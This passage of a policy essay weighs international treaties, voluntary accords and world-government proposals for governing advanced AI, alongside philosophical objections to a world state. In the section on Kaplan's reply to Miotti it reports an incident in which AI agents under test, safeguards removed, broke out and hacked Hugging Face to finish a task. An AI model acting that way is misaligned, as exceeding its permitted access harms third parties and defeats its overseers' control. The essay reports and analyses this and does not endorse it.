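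His prediction that governments would refuse depends on what they think they could gain by building superintelligence. Suppose a government values getting there first and safely at 100, a catastrophe at −1,000, and staying within the treaty at 0. If p is the chance that building it ends in catastrophe, the expected value of building it is

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000

This is positive only if p is below 1/11 (about 9 percent). A government that shared MIRI's fears would have no reason to cheat, while one that put the risk at 2 percent would expect to gain 78. The values are invented, but two governments with identical interests could still disagree about the treaty because they disagreed about p, which nobody can measure. If a government also expects its rival to go ahead regardless, restraint no longer protects it from the catastrophe, so it has less reason to stay in the treaty.

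Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They propose reaching one in stages, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges, and expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. Thierer could fairly object that this assumes leaders will come to share MIRI's view of the danger.

### Could restrictions push AI out of sight?

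Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting these models could make the world less safe if people have no supervised alternative, because users would turn to informal channels or to foreign providers that nobody audits. Restrictions would also be hardest on poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so downloading a model is often a country's best way to have AI under its own control.

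Gomes's evidence comes mainly from American export controls on chips. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek also produced a strong open-weight model despite the controls.

The smuggling was small compared with the world's supply of chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips, out of roughly 20 million. This was only one network, and the authorities caught it, so the total smuggled is certainly higher. Export controls that one country imposes on its rival are also a poor guide to how well a treaty that both have joined would work, because China currently has no reason to help the United States stop smugglers.

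The draft limits only large-scale further training and leaves alone the open-weight models people already have, which would be impossible to withdraw. It also gives member countries access to chips. Gomes's objection therefore counts more against a ban on downloads than against a limit on training, though the draft would still stop developers from releasing new models trained above the ceiling. Gomes would instead build safeguards into the chips and create an international body similar to the IAEA. That would allow more openness, but it would depend even more on hardware that Ansari says still needs research.

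### Could enforcement start a war?

The most dangerous part of the draft is its permission to use force. Each government decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough, so a false report could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. Members promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty has made no such promise, and a nuclear-armed one could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Force can also destroy the verification it is supposed to support, as in Iran, where inspectors lost track of the uranium after the bombing.

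David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Scher and colleagues add that states already attack weapons programmes without a treaty to restrain them. They think stating the conditions for an attack in advance would deter violators and make it harder for a government to use the danger as a pretext for conquest.

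These replies are reasonable when the offender is a small country and the great powers are united. They offer little help if the United States suspects China of a breach, or the reverse. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, and either could block the council from ruling against it. Saint-Pierre's league and Kelsen's court had the same weakness.

Scher and colleagues mention that the two could enforce the treaty between them without missiles if each let the other install switches in its data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. Ansari considers off-switches in chips a matter for research and remote disabling politically speculative, because few governments would let a foreign power turn off computers they depend on. Mutual switches could also make a crisis worse. If one side could disable the other's chips before losing its own, each would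 have a reason to act first, as in Bostrom's example of the safe first strike. The switches would need to give neither side an advantage from acting first, and the draft includes no design for that.

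## How much authority over AI have states given up?

Only draft treaties provide for foreign inspectors in data centres or a council that can order chips destroyed. Governments and companies have signed many documents about AI since 2023. How much authority these documents transfer depends on whether they are binding, who checks compliance, who decides whether someone has broken them, and what happens if someone has.

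### What governments and companies have signed

The table lists the main instruments as they stood in late 2026. The last row adds the EU's AI Act for comparison, though it is a law rather than an international agreement.

| Instrument | Binding force | Inspection | Who judges a breach | Penalties | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Binding once in force, which needs more ratifications | None; members report on themselves | No court; members negotiate | None | China; the US has signed but not ratified |
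| UN scientific panel (2025) | None; it advises | None | Nobody | None | The US opposed it |
| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | None; it is a forum | None | Nobody | None | Open to every UN member |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Independent audits | Company boards; Trump plans an oversight board | None | All other governments, Microsoft, Chinese companies |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Nobody | None | US, China, Google, Meta |
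| World AI Cooperation Organization (China's 2025 proposal) | None proposed | None proposed | Nobody | None proposed | US |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law in 27 countries | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | The Commission, then the EU's courts | Fines, removal from the EU market | Everyone outside the EU, unless they sell there |

The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the organisation's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first internationally binding legal text on AI. The convention does not yet bind anyone, because it takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 countries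 and the EU as signatories, and by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

None of the EU's 27 countries is on the list, because the EU joined for all of them. This is a real transfer of authority, since France and Germany will have duties under a treaty they did not sign. But the duties are light. Members must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and report on how they do it. They don't have to apply the convention to national security, and they have some choice about how to apply it to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

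In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and others. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can still embarrass people with its warnings. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, the panel warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling". The warning came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

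On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that legislation might follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

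The governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with ten companies. In the official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The companies also promised ways to shut their models down, and the signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. But they set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

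China's proposal is the vaguest of these. In July 2025, its premier suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate rules and share technology. The organization would fit two of Maas and Villalobos's seven models, policy coordination and benefit distribution, and would not enforce anything.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his complaint that global institutions "correspond to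 the reality of the world in 1945".

The next day he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice. He wanted countries to use both to agree on minimum standards for advanced AI and ways to verify its risks. He also asked for a binding treaty on weapons that select and kill people without human control, and said that only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He argued that companies must be accountable too, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. He closed by appealing to the UN's founders, who he said understood "that power must answer to law" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

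Guterres's comparison with aircraft and medicines is a good one, but it weakens the UN's case, because national authorities license these products and national courts hear the lawsuits when one fails. He did not explain who would penalise a government that ignored the overseers. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom governments had not yet chosen when he spoke, will have to meet the deadline.

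### What the United States, China and smaller states want

The day after the panel's warning in September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), the United States had also refused to sign a much milder declaration that 58 countries, including China, accepted at a Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. It said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports.

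American officials still attend such meetings. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took part in the discussions that produced the Paris Call in November, though the United States did not sign it. The country's position has changed a lot in three years. Under President Joe Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside China in November 2023 and the Council of Europe's convention in 2024. Neither agreement obliged it to do anything difficult.

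China talks much more warmly about global governance, but wants it to run through bodies in which governments decide. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommends a framework centred on the UN. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for leaving less room for cooperation. China would give up little authority under a UN framework, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations and China has a veto in the Security Council.

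China has also published guidelines for trustworthy AI that address the risk of people losing control of it, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. A government that takes this risk seriously has less reason to cheat on a treaty. But China's own guidelines do not commit it to admitting foreign inspectors. A country that trails the leader also has a selfish reason to want limits on the race.

Smaller states want both to restrain the leaders in AI and to catch up with them. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. At the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit proposed regional pools of processors so that poorer countries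 would have a basic amount of computing power.

Weak states have the least to lose from global oversight. Barbados cannot stop an American company from training a dangerous model, so an international body that could would protect Barbados without taking away any power it has now. Wendt likewise expected weak states to favour a world state and great powers to be reluctant. But the countries most enthusiastic about oversight own very few of the data centres that inspectors would need to enter.

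### The campaign to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to go straight to a ban. Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, makes the case in the *Persuasion* article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Nuclear weapons are tools that people decide to use, he argues, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any country's security forces, so no government would benefit from building one, even if it came first. Researchers do not know how to control such a system, and a single company that solved the problem could not stop a careless rival from going ahead.

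He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that do the same. If anyone outside the group tried to build it, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He thinks the members could monitor chips and data centres well enough for now, but perhaps not in a few years. He proposes no court, so the members would judge for themselves who was breaking the ban.

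The campaign has unusually varied support. Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, were among those who called for a ban in 2025. More than 150 British and Canadian legislators have asked for binding limits. Miotti repeated his demand in *Time* in September 2026, arguing that governments should act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

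Miotti concedes that the US government has little interest in cooperation, but replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. This comparison is poor because the Non-Proliferation Treaty only took effect in 1970, so it cannot explain the first 25 years, and fear of retaliation probably explains much of the rest. Miotti also thinks the disaster happens when somebody builds a superintelligence, so he should count the countries that have built nuclear weapons rather than their use in war. Ten countries have built them, including South Africa, and a ban on superintelligence that failed ten times would be useless.

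Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social effects of AI at Stanford, answered Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He objects that no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from today's systems, or forbidden research from ordinary research, so governments could only enforce the ban by stopping all the research. Data centres also stream films and process shopping orders, and he says that inferring a superintelligence project from a large building is like assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. He would regulate what people do with AI instead, and fears that a ban would deprive the world of vaccines, safer cars and other protection against disasters.

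Kaplan's point about definitions is a serious problem for Miotti's essay, which never defines exactly what would be illegal. It is less of a problem for the draft treaties, because they limit training compute, which inspectors can check. The speedboat comparison also helps Miotti more than Kaplan realises, because coastguards do stop and search speedboats.

Kaplan disagrees more deeply about the danger, because he thinks computers have no goals apart from their instructions. He cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards and told it to look for advanced attacks. The model broke out, finished the task and reported its results. This fairly answers the fear that a machine will develop ambitions of its own, but a system that breaks into another company's computers to do well on a test is dangerous whether or not it has goals of its own.

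National laws could do some of this without a treaty. Aguirre wants each country to license AI developers, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that refuse to comply from its market. No state would give up any authority. But enforcement depends on how much a company needs the market, so it would work far better for the United States or the EU than for Barbados.

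### Do companies hold a kind of sovereignty over AI?

States may have less authority over AI to give up than they suppose. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue that a few companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and where. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman ran an AI company at the time and now leads Microsoft's AI work. They describe a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have powers in their own domains that once belonged only to states. They argue that rules governments write alone will fail because governments neither understand nor control the technology.

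They therefore want companies to attend summits on AI and sign the agreements. States would keep a final veto, and would have to guard against companies bending the rules in their own favour. The agreements would feed into three sets of institutions: a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, arms control between the United States and China, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that could respond to emergencies and order the removal of a dangerous model from the internet. Suleyman had an obvious interest in this plan, which would have given his company a place at the summits.

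Companies control AI in practice but have no sovereignty over it, because governments can overrule them whenever they choose. Miotti reports that the Trump administration did so in 2026, when it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models and the company had to disable the models.

AI companies do not even fully control the pace of their own work. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. A sovereign state could order a halt, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the companies need a government to change their incentives.

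Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, offer a more accurate picture. They expect states and companies to compete while depending on each other, because governments now need private technology to do some of their own jobs. They do not expect companies to replace states. India, for example, says it must have its own "sovereign AI", while the American company Nvidia sells its chips to governments as a way of getting it. Bremmer and Suleyman's claim is therefore much stronger for a country that buys AI than for one whose laws govern the seller.

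The two company agreements of 2026, the Paris Call and the White House accord, are a reasonable test of Bremmer and Suleyman's recommendations. As they recommended, the Paris Call puts companies and states on the same list of signatories. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, which suggests that an American company finds it harder to refuse its own government than a foreign one. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted the consequences of leaving to be serious enough to deter cheating, but a company that abandons either agreement risks only its reputation.

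### Why there is nothing for a court to enforce

Outside the EU, no instrument in the table provides for a judge, and a judge would have few precise rules to apply. Suppose a company that signed the Paris Call releases a powerful model without outside testing. It can say that testing was not "appropriate" in this case, and the text contains no standard for deciding whether that is true. Kelsen wanted states to create the court before the parliament, but with AI, governments would first have to agree on rules precise enough for a court to apply.

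Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the company sees a 50 percent chance of a fine that large, the threat would deter only breaches worth less than €300 million to it, which is not much in a race for the leading model. Removing the model from a market of 450 million people is a stronger threat, and an example of outcasting. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, so the EU's governments kept their authority over the systems most likely to matter in a war.

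National law may also give the voluntary promises more force than they seem to have. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, has sued companies for breaking their published privacy promises. It could try the same with a company that advertised its safety audits and then ignored them, but the government that negotiated the accord would decide whether to sue.

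Each of these routes ends with a national authority that can collect a fine or close a business. Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's convention with a declaration that the convention will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control. Ukraine is still the legal sovereign of that territory, but it has no officials there to carry out the convention.

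## Would a world authority be worse than the disorder it prevents?

States have kept nearly all their authority over AI, partly for selfish reasons. But many philosophers and political scientists think a world authority would be dangerous even if states were willing to create one. Some fear it would be too strong, others that it would be too weak, and Kant feared both.

### Kant's "soulless despotism"

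Kant wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He thought a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy, so people would lose their freedom and then return to the disorder the state was meant to prevent.

Some scholars, including Pauline Kleingeld, think Kant objected only to creating a world state by conquest. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and still expected them to improve. On Fang's reading, a world state would lack two protections against despotism that ordinary states have. Citizens of an ordinary state join in public debate because public affairs are close enough to their own lives to interest them. Its ruler may have to fight neighbouring states and needs a rich country to do so, so he leaves merchants and manufacturers some freedom.

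Size alone is a weaker objection to a world state now than in Kant's day. India has over 1.4 billion people, more than lived in the whole world when he wrote, and it has been a democracy for nearly all of its independent history. Its government suspended civil liberties in 1975, and voters removed it two years later. But India has neighbours, so we can't infer from its history how a state with none would behave.

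In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Campbell Craig argues instead, following Deudney, that the lack of neighbours would make a world government less oppressive. Governments use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreigners to blame. But rulers can also use domestic threats to justify such measures. An authority created to stop secret bomb-makers or illegal AI projects would face a permanent emergency at home, because anybody might be hiding a laboratory.

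Craig also replies that Kant lived before a war could kill most of humanity. The possibility of such a war makes the alternative to a world authority worse, without making a world tyranny less likely.

### A prize worth a civil war

Waltz's warning that states would fight to control a world government applies even if it never becomes a tyranny. In his view, the stronger it became, the more states would gain by capturing it. The prospect of a world government would therefore be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". The American philosopher John Rawls partly agreed. He expected a world government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom.

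Somalia gives Waltz some support. Attempts to rebuild a central government there in the 1990s often set off fighting, because each clan feared what its rivals would do with the ministries, the army and the foreign aid.

The natural remedy is to give a world authority less power, so that there is less to gain by seizing it. Yael Tamir, a political theorist and former Israeli minister, would keep little power at the centre and have the lowest suitable level of government decide each matter. Pogge, likewise, would divide ultimate authority between states and a central body.

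The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks a division of powers between a world authority and states cannot last, because sovereignty is indivisible. Sooner or later the authority and a state will disagree about which of them should decide an issue. In his view, unless the authority can make the final decision and enforce it with sanctions, the states return to a state of nature.

The EU is evidence against Tännsjö's view, because it has survived decades of disagreement between its court and Germany's constitutional court about which has the last word. But no EU member expects another to attack it. In the United States, the North and South disagreed about whether a state could leave the union, and a civil war settled the matter. Tännsjö is therefore probably wrong about trade and currency but right about weapons. Tamir's remedy has a related weakness, because a centre too weak to be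 worth capturing would also be too weak to disarm a great power.

Secession would be especially difficult for a world state. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, discusses it as a problem for a state whose main purpose is to prevent nuclear war. A region that left could build its own nuclear weapons, so the authority would have a strong reason to keep it in by force. Using force might start the nuclear war that the authority was created to prevent.

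### Nowhere to emigrate

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, favours open borders and dislikes nationalism, but he opposes world government because nobody could leave it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that people choose a government more effectively by moving than by voting, because a family that moves abroad gets different laws and courts, while one ballot almost never changes who wins. Countries that compete for workers and investment also have a reason to govern better, and they can copy each other's successes.

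Most people cannot easily use this exit now. Fewer than 4 in 100 live outside the country where they were born. Those with the most reason to leave often can't, because their own government won't let them out or no other will let them in. The political scientist Luis Cabrera regards the present system as the bigger obstacle to people's rights, because each state, rich or poor, favours its own citizens. In *Global Government Revisited* (2017), he concludes that securing core rights for everyone will probably require a democratic world government.

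A world government could open the borders between its provinces, as Somin admits, and far more people might move. They still couldn't escape the central government's bad decisions by moving. Whether they would be better off depends on how much the central government decides.

Somin also worries about voters' ignorance. Because a single vote hardly ever matters, most people sensibly spend little time studying politics. He expects the problem to get worse in a world election, partly because each vote would matter even less. That reason is weak, since the chance of casting the deciding vote is already close to zero in any large country. His better reason is that Americans would have to judge policies for Africa and China, and Africans and Chinese policies for America, with very little knowledge of each other's lives.

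Cabrera would answer many of these worries with democracy, and other supporters would add a federal constitution. Somin replies that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have steadily gained power, especially in crises. American federal spending was about 2 or 3 percent of national output before the First World War and is more than a fifth now. He is right about the trend, but none of the three countries became a dictatorship, so their history is weak evidence that growing central power leads to tyranny.

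Somin also considers a democratic world government that has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, but the correct figure is 63 percent, because 37 percent is the chance that the government stays democratic.

### Could totalitarianism become permanent?

A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of life. The totalitarian governments of the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China together killed about 100 million civilians, but their worst periods ended within decades. The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether it was luck that they ended so soon, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

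Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes fell or reformed mostly because of other countries. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home and were removed by defeat in war. Stalin and Mao stayed secure while millions of their people starved, and reform came under their successors, when conditions were better. Those successors could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind until a stronger neighbour can overthrow it.

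A totalitarian world state would have no such dilemma, because its leaders would have no freer country to compare theirs with and it could stagnate without losing a war. New technology might also solve the problem of succession. The party could use brain scans or genetic tests to keep doubters out of office, or life-extending drugs could keep one leader in power for centuries. Caplan expects better surveillance to matter less, because the old regimes already succeeded in frightening their subjects, and the danger to them came from hidden sceptics at the top.

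He gave his own estimates of the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and then lasts at least another 1,000.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None; his overall estimate | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use them | 3% |
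| The same tests, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

If the overall figure is 5 percent and the figure is 25 percent under a world state, Caplan must have thought a world state at most about 20 percent likely. He admits all this is guesswork. The collapse of the Soviet bloc, for instance, counts as roughly one observation, because each regime's fall helped bring down the next.

The gap between 0.1 and 25 percent also exaggerates what governments can achieve by refusing to unite. The lower figure applies only if the number of countries does not fall, which nobody can guarantee. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest, and that a democratic world government might better protect people from this. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could conquer anyone. If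 he is wrong, staying separate is much less safe than his table implies.

Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters could lead people to create a world government that becomes a lasting tyranny. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that this possibility deserved thought but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

### Law in the interests of the strong

Caplan and Somin imagine a world government that starts out good and later becomes bad. Some postcolonial critics think one is already forming and has served the powerful from the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar of international law, who describes the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as parts of a "nascent global state" with an imperial character. In his view, they take economic decisions away from poorer countries to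 benefit powerful states and international business.

The history of the idea gives these critics good reason to be suspicious. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a "New Republic" under Anglo-American leadership, and his later plans for a world state still included a mission to civilise other peoples.

Glen Coulthard, an Indigenous political theorist, raises a problem for Wendt's expectation that the struggle for recognition will end once a world state recognises everyone. Coulthard studied peoples who live under states that settlers founded, and argues that recognition can strengthen the settlers' power when their state sets the terms. A weak people could gain full legal status in a world state and still have to live by rules that others wrote.

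Cabrera has tried to answer the charge that world government is arrogant. The World Government Research Network's *New and Notable Publications* describes his interviews with Dalits, people at the bottom of India's caste system, who take complaints about discrimination to United Nations bodies. Their opponents in the ruling party call them disloyal and suspect them of helping Western imperialists. For these activists, outside institutions protect against domination at home, and sovereignty helps the people who dominate them. Cabrera concludes that global institutions should treat all people as political equals who can formally challenge what the powerful do.

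His example shows that weak groups can benefit from a body above the state. But the UN committees the Dalits use can only criticise India. A body with an army could help them much more, but it would also be much more dangerous to them if it didn't take their side.

A democratic world government might worry powerful countries more than weak ones. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people, while Indians and Chinese together are about 35 percent. The great powers would therefore probably insist on special rights, as they did when they founded the UN. The draft treaty on superintelligence also gives the United States and China vetoes that other members lack.

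### Comparing the two dangers

Craig thinks these risks are worth taking. He argues that nuclear deterrence must eventually fail and that only a world government with control over security can prevent a nuclear holocaust. He thinks looser cooperation would not be enough because it leaves a great power free to start a war. Somin answers that governments have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 largely because they feared retaliation by other nuclear-armed states. A tyrannical world government with the only nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without that fear.

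Their disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose that separate states run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year. Over a century this adds up to about 63 percent. Suppose also that a world authority has a one-time 30 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and that if it avoids this, a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe remains. The chance of at least one of these disasters is

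1 − 0.7 × 0.999¹⁰⁰

or about 37 percent. The authority looks much safer, but modest changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Disaster within a century, separate states | Disaster within a century, world authority |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 63% | 37% |
| Separate states' yearly risk is 0.5% | 39% | 37% |
| Separate states' yearly risk is 0.3% | 26% | 37% |
| Separate states' risk starts at 1% and halves every decade | 18% | 37% |
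| Chance of lasting tyranny is 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Tyranny has Somin's yearly risk of 1%, not a one-time risk of 30% | 63% | 67% |

Which option is safer also depends on the period considered. With the original inputs, separate states are safer for the first 39 years because the authority's biggest risk comes at the start. Anyone who expects a safer way of handling dangerous technology within a few decades therefore has a reason to wait before creating an authority.

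All these totals give equal weight to tyranny and catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a weight of 1 and a lasting tyranny a weight of k, the expected harm over the century is about 0.63 for separate states and 0.3k + 0.07 for the authority. The two are equal when k is about 1.9. If lasting tyranny is more than twice as bad as the catastrophe, separate states therefore have the lower expected harm, even with the inputs that first favoured the authority.

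People can reasonably disagree about k. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, because people would suffer under it without end. Others would prefer almost any life to none, or would point out that humanity might one day escape a tyranny but could not recover from extinction. The kind of catastrophe also matters. Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at the death of 15 percent of humanity, a loss from which the world could rebuild.

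Nobody can measure how likely a world government is to become a tyranny, because none has ever existed, and the record of nuclear peace is too short to settle the yearly risk of war. Both risks also depend on how the authority comes about. One that forms after a terrible war may inherit generals and emergency powers, while one that grows slowly from treaties may never become strong enough to lower the risk of war to 0.1 percent.

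Caplan's estimate of a 25 percent risk over 1,000 years equals a steady yearly risk of about 0.03 percent. Even that figure favours a world government if separate states run a higher yearly risk of an equally bad disaster and a world government would remove that risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues instead that empowering a global government, as Bostrom proposes, would probably increase the overall risk of permanent disaster, even if some future technology is as dangerous as he fears. Craig's claim that deterrence must eventually fail doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends heavily on whether "eventually" means 50 years or 5,000.

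### Networks of officials

Because both dangers are so uncertain, it makes sense to look for arrangements that reduce one without greatly increasing the other. In *A New World Order*, Slaughter would do this through networks of regulators, judges and legislators, who would share information and agree on standards. Their agreements would have no legal force, but the officials could carry them out at home. For a few problems, she would add supranational judges, as at the World Trade Organization, and national officials would enforce their rulings directly.

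She also wants each court or agency to have international duties of its own, which would give honest institutions some legal support against corrupt ones.

If national regulators shared their findings, a regulator could refuse a licence to a laboratory that had lost its licence in the country next door for skipping safety measures. Such networks cost little to run, and no single office in them is worth capturing.

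The enforcers in Slaughter's networks, however, are national officials who work for the governments that may need restraining. If a great power runs a dangerous project itself, its regulators are unlikely to close it and their foreign colleagues have no authority there, so the networks could not stop a determined great power. Slaughter accepts that only supranational institutions with real power can solve some problems, though she thinks national officials would never hand power to a world government.

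### Many overlapping authorities

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage things they own in common. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how, for centuries, Swiss villagers shared mountain pastures and Spanish farmers shared irrigation water. The users made their own rules, watched one another and punished offenders, usually lightly at first. She later argued that cities, regions, companies and governments should all act on climate change without waiting for a single global treaty. She called a system with many centres of authority polycentric.

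In a polycentric system, the body closest to a problem enforces the rules, with others as backup. If 20 bodies each have a 20 percent chance of noticing an illegal laboratory, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 99 percent. A would-be tyrant would also have to capture many offices instead of one. Some local bodies might survive the fall of a national government, though the Swiss and Spanish communities could usually rely on a state to keep out invaders.

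The approach suits climate change because every cut in emissions helps, even if some countries make none. It suits lethal germs less well, because one careless laboratory can release a germ even if a thousand others are careful. The 20 bodies also stop being independent if they all need the same government's permission to enter its territory. A great power can refuse all of them at once, so they could make its project more expensive and less secret but could not stop it.

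### Mutual restraint

Deudney now considers a top-down world state impractical, but he still wants states to be restrained. He calls his alternative "negarchy", an order in which members restrain one another and none rules. His book *Bounding Power* (2007) borrows from the founders of the United States, who wanted to prevent both war between the American states and a tyranny over them. According to the World Government Research Network, he proposes a "mutual restraint union" that would deal only with the most extreme threats to security.

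For example, members might store their nuclear warheads far from their missiles and let rivals' inspectors watch both. A government that wanted to attack would then need weeks to prepare, and the others would see the preparations. This arrangement would protect against false alarms and panic as well as aggression, and it would not require a world army that somebody could seize.

The members would have to enforce the arrangement themselves. They could delay a determined great power and prepare their own defences, but if that power expelled the inspectors and went ahead, only a war or the threat of one could stop it. Deudney's American model had the same weakness. The union lasted about 70 years before the Civil War, and the federal government then needed some two million soldiers to restore it. The philosopher Robert Goodin compares today's UN to the even looser American union of the 1780s,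 which had formal authority over war but relied on its member states for troops and money.

### Power over one technology

A world authority could also have supreme power in one field and none in any other. The Baruch Plan would have created such a body for atomic energy. A small working example is the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, which governments set up in 1994 to control mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. The United States never joined, and the authority has no navy to stop American companies from mining there. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for such mining under American law.

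An authority over AI chips or dangerous germs could have inspectors and even own the most dangerous facilities. If a small country cheated, the great powers could enforce the authority's decisions together. If a great power cheated, the authority could warn the others and provide evidence, but they would have to decide whether to fight. Giving the authority its own army would solve this only if the army could defeat a nuclear power, and then the army would give it more power than its control over one technology.

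A narrow authority may also be hard to keep narrow. Caplan imagines a global environmental agency that needs so much control over energy, farming and industry that it gradually becomes a government. Somin adds that voters may not notice a world state growing this way, because nobody calls it one.

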